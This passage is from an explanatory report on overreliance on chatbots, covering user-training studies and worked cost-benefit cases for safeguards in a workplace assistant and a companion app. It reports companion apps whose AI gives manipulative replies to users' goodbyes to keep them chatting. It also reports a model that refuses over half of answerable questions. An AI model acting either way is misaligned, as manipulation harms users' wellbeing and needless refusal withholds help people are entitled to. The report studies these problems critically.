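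The workshop did better, but on a different test. Clerc and colleagues suggested a prompt for each science problem, and half of their suggestions left out information that the chatbot needed. Trained pupils rejected more of these poor prompts than untrained pupils did. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils. They also got modestly better marks. The study didn't test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. If those pupils were less diligent than the rest, the results overstate the workshop's benefit.

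Some earlier trials of short texts succeeded. Puppart and Aru cite one by Chiang and Yin, in which a warning that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance, and one by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and needless rejection of the AI's advice. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems in such experiments differently from a chatbot. Chiang and Yin's warning may also have worked because it told people when to be careful. General suspicion seems to do little good. Peters and Scharlau urged people to distrust an AI that was helping them sort images of shapes, and this tended to make their performance worse, according to TRR 318's *Study published*, a news item from a German research centre.

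None of the studies with known follow-up times tested people more than two days after the training. Suppose a lesson raises the share of answers that a pupil checks from 30% to 60%, and half of the remaining gain disappears every three months. If each check catches 80% of errors, 52% of errors get through just after the lesson, but an average of about 68% get through over the first year. A test two days after the lesson would miss nearly all of that decline. But pupils who use chatbots every day might keep practising and lose none of the gain.

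### Teaching people where a model fails

A more specific lesson would list the kinds of questions that a model tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for these in a set of school maths problems. They counted a type of problem as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of the problems of that type wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%.

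Someone who learned GPT-4o's weakness perfectly could therefore avoid at most about a ninth of its errors on these problems. Someone who switched between the two models would also have to learn a different weakness for each. Both models are now old, and companies still replace their models often, so any list of weaknesses goes out of date.

In Stringham and colleagues' user study, teaching people these patterns made them better at predicting when the model would fail, but didn't make their final answers more accurate. This makes sense, because someone who knows that a chatbot is bad at a type of equation may not be able to solve the equation either. The lesson is more useful when people have a reliable alternative, as the father with the bottle did.

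Knowing the subject protects people only partly, as it did the radiologists who rated mammograms. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors gave wrong answers 66% of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 75.5% for members of the public. A short course in AI is unlikely to protect users much more than knowledge of tutoring protected the tutors.

### Knowing about AI and overrating one's results

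Training could backfire if it makes people feel more competent than they are. In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants solved an average of 13.0 out of 20 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. Those who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more.

The link between technical knowledge and overestimation is weak, with a correlation of 0.21, so knowledge accounted for only about 4% of the variation. People also rated their own knowledge, so those who overrate themselves in general may have overrated both their knowledge and their scores. The study didn't train anyone, so it can't show that a course in AI makes people overconfident.

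Using AI also doesn't seem to be the main cause of the overconfidence. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues offered 452 people a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores. People who used ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, and people who worked without it by 3.9. ChatGPT raised people's scores from 9.7 to 13.3, but they were no better at judging how well they had done.

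The users added little, which is the more worrying result for anyone relying on their vigilance. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 on the same problems, slightly more than people working with it in either study. In the first study, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

*The Decision to Verify* reports a more hopeful result: people who said they knew more about chatbots answered more accurately when the chatbot was wrong. Both findings could be true, since knowing about AI may help people catch some errors while also making them too sure that they caught the rest. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI didn't reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. A school or employer should therefore judge a course by the errors people catch afterwards, not by how much they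 feel they have learned.

### Monitoring one's own companion use

No one appears to have published a trial of whether training reduces emotional overreliance. Clerc and colleagues explicitly left out spotting sycophancy and deciding when not to use AI, two skills that would matter for reducing such overreliance.

The nearest evidence concerns persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who trained by playing the role of a language model scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), but not significantly higher on recognising persuasion by AI (5.53 against 5.42). Users who understand how a chatbot produces text may therefore still give in to its emotional appeals not to leave.

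Training against dependence would also have to teach users of companion chatbots to notice a pattern in their own behaviour over weeks, when the habit may already be affecting their judgement.

People aren't good at predicting how much they will use AI, even for trivial tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easy versions, some as simple as adding 27 and 56, the figures were 20% and 38%. The study found no evidence that using AI saved people time or effort. It didn't test companion chats, but there is little reason to think that lonely people predict their use of those any better.

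A phone's record of screen time is more reliable than a user's memory, but it shows only how long she spent on an app. A student who has begun to withdraw from her friends would learn more by also comparing how often she saw them this month and last month. A friend or parent may notice the change before she does, which is a reason to teach the signs of dependence to families and teachers as well as to users.

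Companion users may benefit most from learning how to depend less on willpower. If the student resolves to stop after two hours, she has to keep that resolution on 200 evenings a year, whereas she has to decide only once if she sets a time limit on her phone and gives a friend the passcode. The lesson would still be an administrative control, but the limit would be closer to an engineering control, and it could cover every companion app on her phone. The lesson wouldn't help someone who doesn't want to stop.

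### What large companies publish about overreliance

Few large companies mention overreliance in public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks, among them "overreliance and unsafe use", a category that includes emotional dependence. Only 6% of the largest 100 companies acknowledged this risk, while 41% acknowledged the risk of discrimination. Among the largest 1,000 companies, an estimated 1.5% acknowledge overreliance (95% interval 0.6% to 5.5%).

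The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't publicly traded when the researchers chose the companies. A company may also manage a risk without writing about it, so the 6% doesn't measure how many companies address overreliance.

Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was for. The share of their measures against overreliance that ask users to be careful is therefore unknown. Saeri and colleagues do quote five companies on overreliance, and the quoted measures differ in who has to act.

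| Company | What it says | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Be aware of the risk of overreliance" | The user |
| SAP | Its AI must not encourage affection or empathy, and must signal that social interaction is simulated | The developer, though users must heed the signal |
| L'Oréal | It won't over-rely on algorithms without safeguards and human oversight | The company itself |
| Salesforce | People who trust AI too much may amplify its errors | Nobody in particular |
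| Palantir | People supervising automated vehicles may be unready to take over in an emergency | Nobody in particular |

Of the five examples, only Microsoft's directly asks users to be careful. The researchers picked the five as illustrations, so they don't show how common such requests are. By the hierarchy's reasoning, SAP's rule against encouraging affection is the most promising of them, provided its products follow it. Palantir's example is a reason not to rely on vigilance, because people can't stay ready to step in after long periods in which nothing goes wrong.

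### When training is worth it

Training has an advantage over any feature of a chatbot because it stays with people when they change products. A teenager who leaves an app with strict limits for one without any keeps whatever she learned. A habit of checking doses against the label works with every chatbot, including future ones and those that no law covers.

Training is also sometimes the only control available. A school can block a chatbot on its own network, but it can't retrain the model or control what pupils use at home. A parent may be able to do even less once a child has their own phone. In these cases the alternative to training is doing nothing, so a modest benefit could easily justify two hours of class time.

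Trained people can also push for stronger controls. Sadowski thinks educating workers and buyers has more impact than bringing up AI safety during an inspection, because vendors respond to what buyers ask for. If a school's staff understand why optional settings protect few people, they can refuse to buy a chatbot whose safeguards are off by default.

This argument is much weaker when a developer uses it. If a company can make its chatbot ask which strength of syrup the parent has, it shouldn't offer a video about careful prompting instead. But developers can make training easier for everyone else. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that an ordinary user can't do much with a model's score on a standard test, and recommends simple summaries of how well a model is likely to perform. For example, a parent could be told that a chatbot gets 1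 in 20 questions about doses wrong.

A course that teaches a few specific checks, lets people practise them and repeats them during the year seems likely to work better than a single talk about how AI works. An organisation can test its course by planting errors in a chatbot's answers. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) put plausible false information into a chatbot's answers, gave participants a search engine as well, and measured how much of the false information ended up in their finished work. A school could run this test on trained and untrained classes six months after the course, as long as it also counts how many right answers the pupils reject and tells them afterwards which answers were false.

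## Choosing and checking a set of safeguards: two worked cases

A course in checking is seldom an organisation's only safeguard. In *Hazard Prevention and Control*, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, tells employers to combine controls when no single one fully protects workers.

Two invented products show how someone might choose a set of safeguards and then check it. Every number about the products is illustrative, but the findings from named studies are real.

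### Case A: an employer's assistant

An employer gives its staff an assistant that answers 20,000 questions a week and gets 1,000 of them wrong. For simplicity, we assume that untrained staff accept every answer. The employer can train staff to check answers, which is an administrative control. It can also ask the supplier to make the assistant decline to answer when its confidence is low, which is an engineering control.

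Training alone leaves 760 wrong answers uncaught, if staff check 30% of them and each check catches 80% of errors. Abstention that removes 60% of the wrong answers leaves 400. If the two safeguards work independently, the number left by both is

uncaught errors = N × (1 − a) × (1 − t)

where N is the number of wrong answers, a is the share that abstention removes, and t is the share of the remaining errors that trained staff catch. That gives 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.76 = 304.

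The safeguards overlap, so the employer can't add up what each prevents on its own. Training alone prevents 240 errors and abstention alone prevents 600, but together they prevent 696 instead of 840, because staff can't catch an error they never see. Once abstention is in place, training prevents only 96 more. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk-management standards call for a fresh assessment after each new measure, and this overlap is a good reason to do one.

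### When the safeguards aren't independent

Both safeguards may catch the same errors. The assistant declines to answer when it is unsure, and those answers may also be the ones that look odd to staff. If the 240 errors that trained staff would catch were all among the 600 that the assistant withholds, training would add nothing and 400 errors would remain. If they were all among the other 400, 160 would remain. The employer should probably expect more than 304 errors to remain, since the assistant was confident about most of the errors it didn't withhold.

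Staff may also relax because the assistant now admits doubt. The table shows how much difference that would make.

| Safeguards | Share of remaining errors that staff catch | Uncaught errors a week (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1,000 |
| Training | 24% | 760 |
| Abstention | 0% | 400 |
| Both, working independently | 24% | 304 |
| Both, but staff catch a quarter fewer | 18% | 328 |
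| Both, but staff check half as often | 12% | 352 |
| Both, but staff stop checking | 0% | 400 |

If staff check answers less, the additional errors that get through are at most the 96 that training would have caught, so abstention is still worthwhile in every row. The increase could be larger if staff also use the assistant more. If they ask 50% more questions and check half as often, 528 errors get through.

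It isn't clear that people do relax. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions, and the instructions explained that it gave advice only when this was likely to help. Both groups got advice on the last two. Among people who rated their financial skills highest, abstention raised the share who switched to the AI's recommendation from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among everyone else, the share fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance.

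The share of self-rated experts who didn't take the advice therefore fell by about a quarter, and the row with 328 errors is based on a change of that size. But the AI's advice was always sound, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the experts would also have accepted more wrong advice.

In a second experiment, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people to judge 18 responses each (*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*). Participants showed no sign of extra trust in a system that sometimes refused to answer, rating its answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. Together, the two experiments suggest that the employer should worry most about staff who consider themselves experts.

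The 60% is uncertain too, because a model's tendency to decline to answer can depend on how people talk to it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant cut abstention by 31.9 percentage points in one model, Gemma, when the evidence was neutral. An insistent user raised abstention by 41.3 points in another, gpt-oss. If staff's phrasing halved the share of errors that the assistant withholds to 30%, 532 errors would get through even if staff didn't relax at all.

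### Right answers lost to abstention

Suppose the assistant also withholds 5% of its 19,000 right answers, or 950. It then declines 1,550 questions a week, 61% of which it would have answered correctly. Staff look up all 1,550 elsewhere, at a cost of £2 of their time per question, and get 2% wrong. These 31 errors raise the total with both safeguards from 304 to 335.

If each uncaught error costs £20, adding abstention to training saves £8,500 by preventing 425 errors, and costs £3,100 in staff time. Abstention would cost more than it saves if it withheld more than 17% of right answers, or about 3,200 a week.

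Some models are much more cautious than that. Nahar and colleagues cite a test by Bang and colleagues in which a version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers on the questions it attempted, but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered. At that rate, the employer would lose about 10,800 right answers a week. Looking up everything the assistant declined would cost about £22,800, more than the £20,000 that all 1,000 errors would have cost.

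With the milder 5% figure, the employer should use both safeguards. Checking 30% of the answers the assistant still gives would cost about £1,100 in staff time, at 20p a check, and would save £1,920. Training can also start while the supplier is still working on abstention.

### Case B: a companion app for adults

A companion app has 100,000 adult users, who each have one conversation a day, averaging 30 minutes. The company is considering four safeguards. The user numbers in the table are illustrative, and the likely effects are based on studies of each safeguard where there are any.

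| Safeguard | Level | Users reached | Likely effect | Side effects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove manipulative replies to goodbyes | Elimination, if none remain | About 5,600 conversations a day | People leave about 45 seconds sooner | Very few | Good for time spent, none for dependence |
| Make the model less relationship-seeking | Substitution | All 100,000 | Up to 6 points less sadness at parting, on a 100-point scale; no clear change in loneliness | Less enjoyable at first; some users may grieve for the old version | Good, but from short chats with adults in general |
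| Hard stop after two hours a day | Engineering | 3,000 heavy users | An hour less each, or half an hour if half of the blocked use moves elsewhere | Distress, switching apps, interrupted crises | Weak and indirect |
| Reminder after one hour that users can dismiss | Administrative | 10,000 | 100 conversations end sooner, if 1% of users comply | Slight annoyance | Indirect, from gambling |

The company should remove the manipulative replies first, which would reduce total use by only about 70 hours a day out of 50,000.

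The next safeguard should be a less relationship-seeking model, introduced with notice to users, because it affects every user. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, short daily chats were enough to affect attachment, and no plausible time limit would have prevented those chats.

The hard stop is harder to justify for adults. It affects 3% of users, who may be the most likely to leave for a rival. The company could instead let users set their own limit or an overnight lock, though few may do so. The reminder is easy enough to add anyway.

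Some of these safeguards help each other, so together they may do better than the independence formula predicts. In the longest conversations that De Freitas and colleagues studied, more than half of users said goodbye. Suppose a reminder persuades 100 people to stop chatting, 50 of them say goodbye, and 37% of those get a manipulative reply. About 19 people would face pressure to stay just after deciding to leave, and removing the replies would make the reminder more useful to them. Other safeguards overlap. For example, a less relationship-seeking model would probably plead with users less often, so a separate ban on pleading would add less.

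### When to stop adding safeguards

Neither company can keep adding safeguards forever. British and Australian safety law requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable". HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") quotes the classic definition from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. An employer weighs a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may leave out a measure only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's examples, £1 million is obviously too much to spend on preventing five bruised knees, but not on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

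The test therefore favours safety, and an employer may have to adopt a measure that costs more than it saves. Roughly, it can leave out a measure only if

cost > D × benefit

where D is the degree of disproportion that counts as gross. HSE has no fixed formula for D. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives some rules of thumb, which HSE traces to a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

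In Case A, a lower-level safeguard can be the better choice under the test. Suppose the employer is considering two more measures against the remaining 335 errors.

| Measure | Level | Weekly cost | Errors prevented | Weekly benefit at £20 an error | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take answers from a checked database | Substitution | £20,000 | 200 | £4,000 | 5 |
| Require a source beside each figure | Administrative | £3,000 | 100 | £2,000 | 1.5 |

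With a D of 3, the employer could skip the database but would have to adopt the rule about sources, even though the rule costs more than it saves. The result depends heavily on the cost of an error. If each error costs £50, the database's ratio falls to 2, so the employer should build it. HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions in this way, particularly when they argue that a measure is too expensive.

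The law protects health and safety, and most of this employer's errors only cost money, so here the test is a guide to decisions and not a legal duty. It would be a legal duty if the errors could injure people. *The Meaning of 'Reasonably Practicable'*, guidance from the national policy agency Safe Work Australia, states that cost is unlikely ever to justify leaving out a suitable measure where death or serious injury is at least moderately likely.

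According to Safe Work Australia, a company first considers how likely and how severe the harm is, what it knows or ought to know about the risk, and which measures are available and suitable. It then works down the hierarchy of controls and considers cost last. It cannot choose a weaker measure just because it is cheaper, and the standard is the same however much money the company has.

A company may also choose a lower-level safeguard because the higher-level one is unsuitable. A measure is unsuitable if it introduces new and higher risks, whatever it costs. If the companion company can't find a way to close a chat without cutting off people in a crisis, it could reasonably choose the reminder over the hard stop.

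Chatbot companies can't yet rely much on established good practice. When a new technology has none, HSE presumes that a company will adopt further measures unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. HSE also warns that a standard isn't reasonably practicable just because a few organisations meet it. Flourish's clean record on goodbyes therefore isn't enough to oblige other companion apps to match it, although doing so appears to require little sacrifice.

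### Who pays when engagement earns revenue

In Case A, the employer pays for both the errors and the safeguards, so it has good reason to choose well. In Case B, users suffer the harm while the company earns money from the time they spend, so it has an incentive to keep them there. All five apps in De Freitas and colleagues' study that used manipulative goodbyes sold premium add-ons, and three of them also showed adverts. Flourish, the only app in the study without such goodbyes, did neither. Six apps are too few to show that the business model causes the manipulation.

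If the app in Case B earns 10p in advertising for each hour of use, or £5,000 a day, removing the manipulative replies would cost it about £7 a day and the hard stop would cost up to £300 a day. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a company to keep the manipulative replies.

The company may also overestimate how much engagement it would lose with a less relationship-seeking model. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions lost much of their early lead in engagement, partly because people came to like the more distant versions more. A company that compared two models in a single session would see the difference at its largest. Kirk and colleagues warn that the short-term preferences typically used to train models have the same flaw.

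It is harder to decide whether lost revenue should count as a cost at all. Safe Work Australia lets companies count lost productivity. A draft HSE checklist, which survives in a copy from the British pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2004), counts lost production only if the company can't recover it. By that reasoning, a company couldn't count a conversation as lost if the user only postponed it until the next day.

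But if income from compulsive use counted in full, the companies with the most harmful products would have the best excuse for not adding safeguards. If two apps did equal harm but one earned ten times as much from users who can't stop, the same safeguard would look ten times as expensive for that app. It would be fairer to leave out any revenue that comes from the harm, such as revenue from the minutes people spend in a chat after trying to leave.

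The checklist also leaves out losses to members of the public. That makes little difference when a pipeline company fits a new valve, but it is a serious gap for a companion app, because a safeguard can take away comfort that users value. The company should list those losses separately and ask users about them, instead of using lost revenue to measure lost comfort.

Responsibility should also depend on who can act. Safe Work Australia's *How to Determine What Is Reasonably Practicable* (2013) explains that the more control a business has over the work, the more it must do. The companion company controls the model, the interface and the price. The employer in Case A can't retrain its assistant, but it can choose another supplier or set a limit on errors in the contract.

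Its supplier may have the wrong incentive too, because a supplier that competes on user ratings has a reason to weaken abstention. Nahar and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining each refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

### Checking the employer's assistant

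The employer can test its safeguards by planting wrong answers. These should be errors that the assistant has made and that abstention does not prevent, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. Like Nahar and colleagues, the employer can prepare a true and a false answer to each question, so that the two sets cover the same topics. It should tell staff about the tests in advance, keep the tests out of urgent or dangerous work, and correct each planted error before anyone acts on it.

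Assigning staff at random to four groups (training, abstention, both or neither) would test the independence assumption. If trained staff catch 24% of planted errors without abstention but only 12% with it, they have relaxed their checking. With 100 people in each group and five planted errors per person, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 5 percentage points, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. A fall from 24% to 12% should still be detectable.

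The employer should also count the correct answers that staff reject. If staff work in several languages, it should run the test in each language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the risk of overreliance by multiplying a model's rate of overconfidence by how often people rely on its confident answers. The risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

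Chat logs are easier to collect but can't replace such a test. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that logs record what users say next but largely miss what they privately believe and later decide. Someone who looks up a figure without mentioning it in the chat leaves the same log as someone who doesn't look it up. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* looked at how people copied, pasted and scrolled, and such patterns could help a manager decide whose finished work to sample.

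### Checking the companion app

The companion company can introduce each change to a random half of its users first and compare them with the other half. The conversations provide some useful measures, such as how long people stay after saying goodbye, how often they repeat that they want to leave, and how often they say that nobody else understands them.

The company has to measure other outcomes with surveys, because a change could improve the conversations without improving anyone's life. It could ask willing users about loneliness, sleep, time with other people and distress when the app is unavailable. It should ask before the change and again one, three and six months after it.

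The surveys must include people who have left the app. If 100 of 1,000 users are dependent on it and 40 of them switch to a rival after a change, 60 of the remaining 960 users are dependent. The rate appears to fall from 10% to about 6%, even though nobody is better off.

Comparing two versions of the app also can't show whether using it helps or harms people overall. For that, the company needs to compare users with people who hardly use it. Kirk and colleagues, for example, recruited a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI once and answered questions again a month later.

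### Retesting after each update

OSHA recommends checking controls at least once a year and whenever equipment or processes change. A model update is a change of equipment, so both companies should retest after each one. Before releasing the update, they can repeat the automated tests, including goodbyes in the companion app and questions with varied wording in the employer's assistant. The manufacturer in Safe Work Australia's worked example reviews its new machine after one month, and that interval would also suit a first round of tests with people.

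A company that updates its model every few weeks can't run a six-month survey for each update. It could hold each update back from a random 5% of users for a month, and run the long survey once a year. Small changes can also add up, so it should compare each new model with both the previous version and the original baseline. OSHA's *Develop and Update a Hazard Control Plan* similarly recommends a formal monitoring system to find controls that have degraded.

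### Signs of failure

Several signs should prompt a company to reconsider its safeguards, even if its main figures look good.

- **Users move to another app.** Use of the company's own companion falls, but people report as much companion use in total as before.
- **Staff turn to a personal chatbot when the assistant declines.** The errors that abstention removed can then come back through a product that the employer doesn't monitor.
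- **People reword a question until they get an answer.** The assistant may be declining too many easy questions, or its abstention may be too easy to talk round.
- **Staff accept more planted errors than they did before abstention.** They have probably relaxed, and the employer should make checks compulsory for the most serious questions.
- **Hours fall but loneliness doesn't.** Time was probably the wrong thing to limit.
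- **The company reports only what it did.** Attendance at a course and the number of reminders shown can both rise while the harm stays the same.

Safe Work Australia advises that it may be reasonable to expect a company to stop an activity if a significant risk of serious harm remains after every affordable measure. The employer could meet that standard by stopping the assistant from answering one type of question. The companion company might have to withdraw one persona, or stop accepting new users until it has fixed the problem.
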